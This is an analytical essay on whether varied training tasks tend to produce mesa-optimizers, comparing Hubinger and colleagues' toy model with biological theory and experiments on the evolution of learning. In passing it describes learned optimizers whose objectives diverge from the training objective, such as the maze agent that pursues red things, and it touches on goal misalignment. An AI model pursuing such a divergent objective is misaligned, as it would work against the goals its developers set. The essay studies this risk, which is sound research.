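# Whether evolutionary conditions for flexible planning predict mesa-optimization in trained networks

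## The question and the terms it needs

Mesa-optimization is a possible outcome of machine learning in which training produces a system that runs its own optimization process. Researchers disagree about how likely it is and what causes it. One argument that it is likely starts from biology. Some animals evolved brains that learn within a lifetime, and at least in humans, those brains also plan by working out where several courses of action would lead before taking any of them. If varied and unpredictable surroundings made such brains useful, then by the same logic, training a neural network on varied and unpredictable tasks should tend to produce networks that search for good actions themselves.

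Earlier work addresses both the biological and machine-learning halves of this inference. In biology, Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Naturalism and teleology*, proposed the "environmental complexity thesis", that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, described two ways of designing a control system. Evolution can fix the whole design in advance when the surroundings are simple and regular, giving each part only the information it needs for its share of the job. In complex, unpredictable surroundings, a design with more knowledge of the whole task does better because it can improvise around obstacles. In machine learning, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that search copes well with diverse environments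 because it can find the best action for each case as it arises.

Godfrey-Smith's thesis is about what cognition is for. Even if it is right, to apply it to neural networks we would still need to know how often a particular kind of cognition evolves where it would be useful.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation) for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A training procedure fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network. They call it the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the trained network also fits the definition, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. They chose the prefix "mesa" as the opposite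 of "meta".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimizer. A cap keeps water in a bottle well because a designer searched among possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. Two systems can behave identically while running different algorithms. For example, one program might play perfect tic-tac-toe by following a short list of rules, and another by searching through possible moves.

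This makes the definition hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general, precise definition of "optimizer", and that networks are so hard to interpret that it would be difficult to judge whether a given one qualifies. Animals pose the same problem. Dennett imagines a child who watches a weaverbird build its nest and then builds an identical one by the same steps. The two processes would look the same on film, though the brains might have very little in common. He suggests putting unusual obstacles in each builder's way and watching how it responds. Such tests give indirect evidence about internal structure in networks as well as birds.

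The distinction matters because a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, an agent that pursues red things earns the same reward as one that pursues doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that pursues red things will navigate competently to the furniture.

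### Evolution and training

Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that offspring inherit the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants become more common. Mutation and recombination produce variants without regard to their usefulness, and survival and reproduction then sort them. Hubinger and colleagues say that the objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry.

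A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights or parameters. A second function, the loss, measures how badly the network does on its training data. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

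Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Training repeats this update many times. Gradient descent and natural selection are both local, meaning that they make small changes to what already exists. A mesa-optimizer that would perform very well may therefore never appear if the partly formed versions that would precede it perform badly.

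In reinforcement learning, where a network acts and receives rewards, an episode is one run on one task, such as a single maze or game. When it ends, the network's short-term state is reset, but its weights carry over. A language model instead has a context window, the text it can take into account at once. In-context learning is adaptation to the contents of that window, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model given a few invented words and their meanings can use them correctly in the next sentence, but not after restarting with an empty window. Researchers dispute which of these, if any, corresponds to an animal's lifetime.

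### From heuristic to planning

"Brains that plan" is the top of a ladder with at least four rungs, and the inference tends to run them together.

The lowest is the heuristic, a fixed rule from situation to response with no search at the time of acting. Dennett's favorite case comes from the beaver researcher Wilsson, who played recordings of running water through loudspeakers. The beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Their rule produces excellent dams in a river, but it produced a useless response when the sound of running water occurred without the water. Among networks, the standard example is an ordinary image classifier. Training tunes it to label pictures accurately, but it generally does not search for anything when it labels one.

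Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits or behavior in response to cues. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, illustrate it with jellyfish. A jellyfish that can't detect predators might protect itself by swimming briskly all the time. *Aglantha digitale* flees when touched and can save its energy otherwise. In their mathematical model, jellyfish that respond to touch can spread through a population of constant swimmers if the energy saved by staying calm when no predator is present exceeds the losses from missed predators plus the upkeep of the sense organ. A comparable network would be a language model that answers French questions in French and German ones in German. The same weights produce both behaviors, and the language of the question is the cue.

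The heuristic and plasticity rungs overlap. The jellyfish's escape is a fixed rule, and the definition of plasticity is broad enough to include the beavers. "Heuristic" describes how a system picks its response, and "plasticity" describes how far the responses of a single genotype can vary.

Learning within a lifetime changes the rule itself. Godfrey-Smith (2018) reports in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, drawing on a review of invertebrate learning, that the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn that one event predicts another. This takes very little machinery. For example, neurons A and B might both connect to neuron C, with only A able to make C fire at first. If A and B are often active together, the link from B to C strengthens until B can make C fire alone. Trial-and-error learning, in which an animal repeats what has paid off, is more demanding, because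 the consequences of an action must affect the tendency to repeat it. Hubinger and colleagues' example of a network that learns in this sense is the one Wang and colleagues trained for *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. It coped with very varied environments without being retrained for each, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it must be running a learning procedure of its own.

Planning means working out the consequences of several possible courses of action before acting. Humans plan, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it is not completely clear that any other animal does. He considers some mammals and birds candidates, and leaves open how to interpret the work on counterfactual thinking in rats. Dennett, in some of his writings, includes even fish. Much of the disagreement is over the definition. For Dennett, it can be enough that an animal uses some sort of information to filter its options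 before trying one. Godfrey-Smith replies that simple association would then count as planning, and that the animal has to assess what each option would lead to. His stricter definition is the relevant one here, because filtering alone does not require search.

TreeQN, by Farquhar and colleagues, is a network that plans. It predicts the results of possible actions within its learned representation of the environment, and uses the resulting tree of outcomes to estimate how good each action is. Its designers built the tree search into the architecture, so TreeQN shows that a network can plan, but not whether training would produce planning without a built-in search.

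A planner of this kind meets the definition of an optimizer, but a learner may not, because simple updates can make a system come to favor whatever has been rewarded without ever comparing options against an objective. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless described networks like Wang's as the closest thing to mesa-optimizers that machine learning had produced at the time.

So evidence that a condition favors one rung is not evidence that it favors the next. The jellyfish model assumes no learning, so anything it shows about complex environments concerns detecting and using cues. The comparative data partly fit the order of the rungs. In the review that Godfrey-Smith uses, every animal known to learn by trial and error belongs to a group that also learns by association, while spiders and wasps have been reported to learn only by association, though he notes that missing reports are weak evidence.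 Abilities above trial and error don't seem to follow the order. Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to a new pair, and stingrays and tortoises can imitate.

New Caledonian crows, skilled tool users, failed a test of causal reasoning that two-year-old children passed. Taylor and colleagues trained both on a puzzle box that sometimes delivered food in a way that should have shown them a new means of getting it. Godfrey-Smith compares the inference to seeing the wind shake fruit from a branch and realizing that one could shake the branch oneself. The children worked out the new method, while the crows repeated what had been rewarded.

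### Existence proof and prediction

Hubinger and colleagues first use evolution to explain their terms. Natural selection is the base optimizer. Most of its products, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has already fixed, but human brains run goal-directed optimization. This is why humans can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, like building computers. The human objective also differs from selection's, since people seldom care how common their alleles (variants of a gene) are in the population, and some choose to have no children.

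A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" qualifies its analogy with evolution: "We do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". The paper offers the analogy as an evocative comparison and "to some extent, an existence proof", with more careful arguments to follow. One of those arguments uses a formal model in which the advantage of learned search grows with the number of distinct tasks. The paper illustrates this model with evolution, contrasting plants with animals that have nervous systems and can therefore "perform their own optimization". This contrast omits several levels of ability in between. For example, the 302-neuron worm has a nervous system and can associate two events, but that ability gives no reason to think that it searches among options.

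Let P(M | V) be the probability that a planner appears under varied conditions, and P(M | U) the probability that one appears under uniform conditions. Humans are an existence proof that planners can evolve under varied conditions, so P(M | V) is greater than zero. A prediction requires P(M | V) to be high, or at least well above P(M | U). Both could be tiny even if the first were a thousand times the second. Estimating P(M | V), or comparing it with P(M | U), would require counting the lineages that lived in varied conditions and never evolved planning, and the human case alone doesn't provide that count. Applying the result to networks also requires assuming that gradient descent responds to variety as natural selection did.

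The human case is an especially poor guide to frequency. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine arguments that engineers can build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. One of these, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, draws an analogy with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Every civilization that evolved would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors, just as it would if intelligence were common. Even so, they think the evolutionary record should raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible, partly because similar abilities have evolved independently in separate lineages. For planning, such evidence would have to come from other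 animals, where Godfrey-Smith finds the matter unclear.

Critics of evolutionary analogies in AI safety have mostly disputed claims about how fast inner optimizers would improve or what they would pursue, which are separate from the question of whether they arise at all. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference that gradient descent will create an inner process whose capabilities grow much faster than gradient descent itself could add them. *the evolution argument sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concerns mismatched goals. It accepts that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the criterion of selection, a modest claim it credits to Hubinger and colleagues, but argues that evolution supports nothing much stronger. The essay's more general complaint, that direct evidence about trained systems should outweigh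 a loose analogy, does apply here wherever experiments on networks address the same question.

The inference from animals to networks relies on several pairings, listed here as someone who accepts it would draw them.

| In the evolution of animals | In the training of networks |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable environments that pose varied problems | Training data that contain many different tasks |
| Change in the right response from one generation to the next | Change in the right response from one training update to the next |
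| A lifetime | An episode, or the contents of a context window |
| The energy a brain consumes | The computation a network uses when it acts |
| A genome, which shapes a brain through development | Weights, which training sets directly |
| Natural selection among whole organisms | Gradient updates to individual weights |
| A brain that plans | A mesa-optimizer |

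## Why varied tasks should favor learned search

The argument for the first pairing in the table, between unpredictable environments and varied training data, doesn't depend on biology. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization. The base optimizer can do this optimization during training by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it when it acts by searching for a good response to the current case. Tuned responses have to work in every case the network will meet, so search should have a greater advantage when the cases vary more.

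*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, repeats this argument and applies it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, describes mesa-optimization as likely in capable systems. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious, claiming only a "pull towards mesa-optimization" in sufficiently diverse environments, which they derived from what they called a toy model.

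### The model

The model measures optimization in bits. One bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so ten bits pick out one policy in about a thousand. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the network must handle N task instances that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of the P bits. The base optimizer spends the rest on tuning, which it has to divide among the N instances. The search needs no dividing, because the network runs it afresh on whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore receives

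(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

To find that x, consider adding one more bit of search. Every instance gains a bit. The cost in training is about f′(x), the slope of f, so each instance loses f′(x)/N bits of tuning. Extra search is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each further bit of search costs more than the last, the best x is where

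f′(x) = N

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As a simple example, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The slope of f is 2x, so the best x is N/2, until x reaches 100 and search uses the whole training budget.

| N | Best x (bits of search) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
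| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

At N = 20, search is favored at the margin, but it supplies only 10 of the 505 bits. A network like this would be a large collection of tuned heuristics with a little search attached, and it would do nearly as well without the search. Search doesn't overtake tuning until N is about 115, so variety can favor search even when the resulting network hardly searches. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger guessed that something similar was true of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly a professional level, and that it probably ran on many heuristics with perhaps a little search.

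The condition f′(x) = N does not include P, so if the training budget at N = 20 were a hundred times larger, the best x would still be 10, out of about 50,000 bits. In this model, longer training on the same tasks makes search a smaller part of what the network does. But larger training runs often use more varied data too, so we can't tell from the model whether search's share grows or shrinks as systems get larger.

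### How many tasks are really different

N is the number of instances that need completely distinct policies, but real tasks overlap. Suppose there are 200 tasks, and 90% of each task's policy is common to all of them. The base optimizer tunes the common part once and the other 10% separately for each task. Adding one bit of tuning to every task then takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 200 = 20.9 bits instead of 200. The effective N is about 21, which puts the network back near the second row of the table. A language model's training data may contain billions of different passages, but they share a grammar, so one set of tuned rules can work for all of them.

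Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They suggest holding all but one level constant and considering what happens as diversity changes at that level. This supports the claim that more variety means more search, other things being equal, but it doesn't provide a way to measure N in a real training set.

The result also depends on dividing tuning evenly across tasks, which follows from assuming that training maximizes performance on the worst-served instance. Gradient descent ordinarily lowers the average loss, which gives common tasks more weight. Suppose training instead maximized the average number of bits per episode. All the tuning would then go to the most common task. If that task made up 5% of episodes, a bit of tuning would be worth 0.05 bits on average, and the condition would become f′(x) =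 1/20 however many rare tasks there were. In practice, returns to tuning a single task diminish, so the tuning would be spread over more tasks. Still, a few very common tasks can keep the effective N far below the number of tasks in the data.

### What a search costs to build

The model also assumes that f does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization "looks the same regardless of what environment it is applied to", though they grant that the independence won't be complete.

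This is the assumption I would expect to fail first.

A search that generated options at random and kept the best would be the same procedure for every task, but it would have to try about 10^15 options to supply the 50 bits in the third row. A usable search needs information about which options are worth considering, and much of that information is specific to the task. For example, a chess program needs a way to judge positions, and a route planner needs distances. If a network had to learn such things separately for every task, f would rise with N. Suppose f(x) = Nx²/20, which matches the earlier f at N = 20. The slope is Nx/10, and setting it equal to N gives x = 10 at every N. Search would still make up a growing share of the total as the tuning for each task shrank, but greater variety would no longer make the search more powerful.

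*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) gives a reason to think that f stays low. People rarely compare complete plans. Someone planning a grocery trip might start with the tightest constraint, a full calendar, find a free slot, and then pick a store near wherever they will be. A planner can also produce its own heuristics by dropping most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version, and using the answer as a guide. If one procedure can generate heuristics for many tasks, a network has to learn that procedure only once. But johnswentworth also suggests that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. New goals in a familiar environment would then add little to f, while new environments would add more.

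Variety might also reduce the training needed. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes a very simple attention model, a network that weighs parts of its input against each other, as it learns to infer linear relationships from examples. Training converges faster when the tasks come from two overlapping families than from one broad family that covers both. The result concerns learning from examples, not search, but it is another reason to doubt that f and the task distribution are independent.

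### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument can apply even to a single task. Training tends to favor simple policies, and a search procedure can be a short description of a very long policy. Their example is a network that must output a path through a maze. A list of turns grows with the maze and could take 10,000 bits for a route with 10,000 two-way junctions, while a general path-finding procedure has the same length for any maze. A base optimizer that strongly favored short descriptions might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one.

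Mazes satisfy the conditions of both arguments, even though those conditions seem opposed. The toy model requires instances that call for different policies, while compression works best on tasks with "common high-level features". Mazes have different solutions, but the same method finds them. This shared method lowers f, which makes search practical. If tasks shared solutions as well, N would be lower and search would be unnecessary. When tasks share neither, as when a classifier has to learn random labels, there is nothing to compress.

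Whether gradient descent favors short descriptions is disputed. In the comments on johnswentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov came to see learned search as more likely because of general-purpose heuristics, but still rejected the compression argument for current networks. Training often includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but small weights are not the same as a short program. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two might be related, since networks with fewer independent features seem to occupy broader regions of low loss. Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux if it held up. Any penalty on running time would push against search.

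Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity to trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In one experiment, each of D training tasks was an urn with its own mix of colored balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from earlier draws. It could memorize the D urns and work out which one the draws came from, or it could estimate the mix from the draws alone. Memorizing gives lower loss on the training tasks, but its description has to include every urn. With t for the amount of training, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

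γt^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss, and the last term is the penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' predictions. In the linear regression version of the experiment, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in those predictions.

Training on more tasks made the networks generalize. Longer training on a fixed set of tasks often made them memorize again, much as a larger P favors tuning in the toy model. Wider networks also memorized more. These results support the claim that variety favors general methods. However, the general method in the urn experiment is to count the colors and make a small correction, which involves no search among options. Compression favors short methods, and for many tasks the shortest adequate method is a formula.

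### Reachability

Both arguments concern which network would score best, but training also has to find that network. Hubinger and colleagues define reachability as how hard it is for a base optimizer to find a given algorithm. Because gradient descent is local, performance has to improve along almost all of some path to the algorithm, but a search algorithm may not improve performance until much of it is in place.

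To include this problem in the worked example, suppose any search at all uses 900 bits before it starts to work, so that f(x) = 900 + x² once x is above zero. At N = 100, the best network with search gets 116 bits per instance, compared with 100 for the best network without it. But a network that has used the 900 bits but can't yet search gets only 91, so a process that accepted only improvements would stay at 100. Below N = 60, search would give no net gain even if training could reach it, although f′(x) = N still has a solution.

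*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports experiments in which small transformers received a graph of points joined by one-way links and had to name the next point on a route from a start to a goal. In ordinary random examples, the goal was usually only a step or two away. A transformer trained on 883 million of these examples did poorly when the goal was farther off, so even that many different examples did not produce a robust search. The same architecture learned to search almost perfectly when the researchers trained it on data designed to make shortcuts fail. They found that its representation of each point stored the set of points reachable from that point, and that successive layers merged these sets. But fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger transformers did not reliably help. These were small models trained from scratch on one task, so the results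 are evidence about how easily models learn to search, not about what the largest models can do.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a more favorable result for depth-first search, which follows one route to a dead end, backs up and tries the next branch. An idealized form of gradient descent can teach this search to a two-layer transformer from a single graph shape, with the points relabeled in every possible way. The transformer can then search any graph with the same number of points. This resembles the one-maze example, but the training data spell out the steps of the search, and the proof assumes a fixed first layer and suitable starting weights. If the starting weights are all equal, then under one common convention the part that backtracks never becomes active. The proof therefore shows that a transformer can learn a search procedure by imitation,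 which is easier than discovering one while being trained only to improve its answers.

### Plants and animals

In the toy model, the contrast Hubinger and colleagues draw between plants and animals with nervous systems corresponds to a difference in x. Natural selection has to spread P over so many situations that the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, must be simple. Animals can add some search of their own.

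The contrast between plants and animals illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it. An oak and a squirrel living in it face the same winters and droughts. If N is a property of the environment, it is about the same for both, so any difference the model predicts in how much they search would have to come from f or from a limit on x. For example, an organism that can't move has fewer actions to choose among. If N instead depends on the organism, because an animal that moves around meets more situations that call for different responses, then some of that variety results from having muscles and a nervous system and can't fully explain why they evolved. Hubinger and colleagues also give no values of P, N or f for any organism, so the contrast can't test the formula.

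Hubinger said on AXRP that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about evolution and humans, and described humans as "relatively non-central" examples of mesa-optimizers. Hubinger suggested that one could model a person as a collection of heuristics that careful search occasionally revises. In the toy model's terms, this is a mixture of tuning and search, and we can't tell from the human example how much variety it took to produce the search.

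## Unpredictable environments and varied training data

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model counts how many different tasks a network faces. Biologists who study the evolution of learning usually ask when the right response changes, and whether an animal can find out in time to benefit. Their main result is that unpredictability alone does not favor learning, because some kinds of unpredictability make learning useless.

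Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, describe two extremes in which learning is a disadvantage. In an environment that never changes, evolution can fix the right behavior in the genes, so an animal that has to learn it is worse off than one born with it. In an environment where the past carries no information about the future, there is nothing to learn, so the ability to learn is again a burden with no benefit. Bergman and Feldman report that the biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that the advantage of learning lies in dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

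Suppose a species of bird lives for a year and eats red and blue berries, and one color is poisonous. If the poisonous color changes from year to year, a bird that tastes each kind once can eat safely for the rest of its life. But if it changes every hour, the bird learns almost nothing by tasting them.

### A rule for when learning pays

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separated the two kinds of change. Their model, as Hollis and Guillette explain in *Associative Learning in Insects*, has one variable for how reliable an animal's experience is and another for how reliably a fixed behavior turns out well. Learning should evolve when experience is more reliable than the fixed behavior.

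Let q be the probability that experience indicates the right response, p the success rate of the best fixed response, and c the cost of learning, measured in the same units. Learning pays when

q − c > p

The table applies this to a choice between two responses, with c = 0.05.

| How the right response changes | p | q | q − c | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Fixed response |
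| At random each generation, but constant within one | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Learning |
| Usually the same, different in one generation out of ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Fixed response |
| At random from moment to moment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Fixed response |

The second and fourth rows are equally unpredictable for a genetically fixed response, since the best one is right half the time in both. They differ only in whether experience helps.

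When learning carries no fitness penalty, the rule also describes an animal that weighs inherited and learned information correctly. Suppose red is the safe color with probability p, and a bird's experience points to blue. The probability that red is safe and the experience misleading is p(1 − q), while the probability that blue is safe and the experience accurate is (1 − p)q. The second is larger exactly when q is greater than p.

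Comparing average success understates the advantage of learning in animals, because numbers of descendants multiply across generations. A type with fixed behavior that leaves four offspring in good generations and one in bad ones averages 2.5, but it grows only fourfold over one good and one bad generation, the same as a type that always leaves two. A learner that reliably leaves 2.2 will outgrow it despite a lower average. Ordinary training adds losses instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't favor steady performance in this way.

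### Selection experiments

Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, describes a fruit fly experiment that came close to Stephens's condition. In every generation, Mery and Kawecki offered flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. At first, one jelly contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later, the researchers replaced both with fresh jellies without quinine, and they bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavor that had not been bitter. The flavor paired with quinine alternated between generations, so a fixed preference would have been right in half of them, whereas a fly that remembered which flavor was bitter could choose correctly in any generation.

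The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but all the selected populations did within two dozen generations. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough training, though the selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. The selected flies also did better at avoiding an odor that the researchers had paired with violent shaking, a task that involved a different behavior and a different sense. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that the effort needed to build search does not grow with the number of tasks. For simple associative learning in flies, improvement from selection on one task carried over to another.

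Testing Dunlap and Stephens's model requires varying both of its quantities: how reliable experience is and how far the best action stays fixed. Dunlap did this over 30 generations of fruit flies. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a doctoral thesis, that the combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. In another experiment, over 40 generations, flies evolved to learn better about whichever cue was reliable, odor or color.

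These results fit the rule well, but another experiment seems at first to contradict it. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, kept the favored flavor the same in every generation. Some populations always had to lay eggs on orange jelly and others on pineapple. Half the populations in each group could first learn from quinine in the wrong jelly, and the rest could not. Each treatment began with eight populations of 150 adults, and selection lasted 47 generations with a few interruptions. By generation 46, the populations exposed to quinine had evolved better learning, even though the favored flavor had never changed. The others showed no detectable learning.

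The explanation is that the inherited preference was still poor. After 46 generations, the surviving populations selected for pineapple with quinine still laid only 45% to 52% of their eggs there without experience to guide them. Mery and Kawecki cite a model by Papaj that predicts this result. In the model, learning remains useful as long as the innate response is worse than the best possible one. So p in the rule has to be the success rate of the best fixed response that selection has actually produced. A constant environment makes p = 1 possible, but evolution may take a long time to reach it, or may never reach it.

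An accidental insecticide poisoning killed 14 of the 39 remaining populations at generation 27, so the later comparisons are based on few populations. The difference in learning at generation 46 was still clear.

Hollis and Guillette raise a broader objection. If learning evolved only where the rule predicts it, some insects should lack it, but researchers have found associative learning in every major insect group they have tested. Hollis and Guillette found it even in larval antlions, which sit and wait for prey and seemed very unlikely to learn. They suggest that simple learning comes with any nervous system, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides it. On this view, the rule may still correctly predict which ability selection favors, but it doesn't explain where learning came from. When Hollis and Guillette wrote, researchers had not tested a few insect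 orders, such as mayflies and termites, so some insects may still turn out to lack associative learning.

Experiments on plasticity in general give less clear results. Bond, Piertney and colleagues (2021), in *Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics*, kept soil mites for 95 weeks, roughly 13 to 30 generations, on a constant, regularly varying or randomly varying food supply with the same average. Theory predicted more plasticity under regular variation and no increase under random variation. By the end, the age at which mites matured depended more on food in both variable treatments than in the constant one, and the two variable treatments did not differ. Food may still have been a usable cue when its supply was random, because a mite can benefit from adjusting its growth to today's food without forecasting next week's. The final comparison used only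 two populations per treatment.

"Random" can also mean different things. Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, exposed fruit flies to constant, regularly cycling or randomly varying temperatures for 11 generations. Flies from the regular cycle evolved better survival, while flies from the random treatment evolved to lay fewer eggs, and the team concludes that variation does not always select for more plasticity. But in the random treatment, they shuffled eight temperatures each Monday and repeated the same daily sequence all week, so each daily pattern lasted for half of a two-week fly generation. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, complain that the meaning of "change" also varies markedly between theoretical models, which makes the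 models' predictions hard to compare.

### The same test in networks

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) apply the biological question to networks in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. They compare in-weights learning, which stores knowledge in a network's parameters during training, to genetic evolution, and in-context learning to plasticity. They are comparing functions, not mechanisms.

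The experiments varied two properties of the training data separately. Environmental stability is how consistent the right response is from one training step to the next, and cue reliability is how well the examples in the prompt indicate that response.

In one task, the network saw ten points from a sine wave and had to predict the wave's height at another position. Ku and colleagues made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the heights of the ten points. To control stability, they updated the wave's amplitude and phase, written together as θ, at every training step:

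θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

Here θ̃ₜ is a new random draw at each step. When α = 0, each wave is unrelated to the previous one, and when α = 1, the wave never changes.

The other task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The network had to label an image, and the prompt contained two labeled images, one of which showed the same character. The network could copy the label from the prompt or recall the one stored in its weights. The labels in the prompt were correct with probability ρ, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 they were useless. At each training step, every hidden label stayed the same with probability γ and flipped otherwise, and the stability of the labels was defined as α = 2γ − 1.

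For each task, Ku and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers at 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of cue reliability. They added nine settings for a later test and ran every setting three times, for a total of 819 training runs of 50,000 steps each.

To find out which source of information a network was using, they gave it prompts whose examples came from a different task than the one it was currently training on. If E_context is the network's error relative to the answer implied by the prompt, and E_weights its error relative to the answer in the current training task, the score is

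S = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights)

A network with an error of 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the training answer would score 0.9, meaning it relied mainly on context. A score near 0 means it relied on its weights. Scores near 0.5 are ambiguous, because a network that had learned neither strategy would also score near 0.5.

The results mostly followed the biological rule. Stable tasks favored in-weights learning, and reliance on context fell sharply as α approached 1. Volatile tasks favored in-context learning if the cues were reliable. In the Omniglot task, cue reliability mattered much more than stability until α reached about 0.95.

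That last result makes sense if p is the accuracy of the labels stored in the weights. Each training step had 128 episodes, so a given character was the query only about once in 13 steps. At α = 0.95, a label that was right 13 steps ago has about a 76% chance of being right now. A prompt label that is correct 90% of the time is more reliable, even though the environment looks quite stable from one step to the next.

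The sine-wave results are harder to interpret because changing α also changes how varied the waves are. Averaging each new draw with the previous value pulls the amplitudes and phases toward the middle of their range. Over many steps, their spread settles at √((1 − α)/(1 + α)) times that of the fresh draws, which is one third at α = 0.8. A single average wave stored in the weights would therefore work better at higher α even if the network ignored the similarity between consecutive steps. The Omniglot task avoids this problem because each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 no matter how slowly the labels change.

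In one departure from biology, Ku and colleagues found that networks kept relying on context even in a perfectly stable environment when the prompt labels in the Omniglot task were always correct. Evolutionary theory suggests that selection should remove plasticity in such an environment, because maintaining it uses resources. They propose that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain plasticity, or that learning to memorize the labels may be too difficult.

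Under the rule, if memory and the prompt are both always right and using the prompt carries no penalty, then p = q and c = 0, so neither strategy is better. A network that has already learned to copy has almost no error left for gradient descent to correct, so it is under little pressure to memorize. If 1 in 20 prompt labels is wrong, copying leaves an error that memorizing can remove. Mery and Kawecki's flies also improved at learning in an environment where the right response never changed, which is a reason not to overstate the contrast with biology.

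### Which strategy appears first

The rule compares the strategies networks end up with, but a network may use a different one early in training. In the Omniglot task with fixed labels, networks began by copying from the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights. Singh and colleagues had described this fading of in-context learning in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). In the sine-wave task at α = 0.8, networks instead relied first on a wave stored in their weights and began to rely on the prompt only later, particularly when its points were accurate.

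Ku and colleagues compare the fading to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that originally appeared only in response to a cue becomes inherited. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings without the usual cross-veins. After he bred from these flies repeatedly, some of their descendants developed such wings without the heat. The parallel is only partial, because Waddington selected directly for the trait, whereas training rewards correct answers regardless of where the network gets them.

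To explain why the strategies appeared in different orders in the two tasks, Ku and colleagues measured how hard each strategy was to learn. They trained networks in settings where only one strategy could work and added up the loss over all of training. By this measure, copying was much easier to learn than memorizing in the Omniglot task, since it only requires matching the query to one of two examples. In the sine-wave task, storing one wave was easier than learning to fit a new wave to ten points. In both tasks, the easier strategy appeared first.

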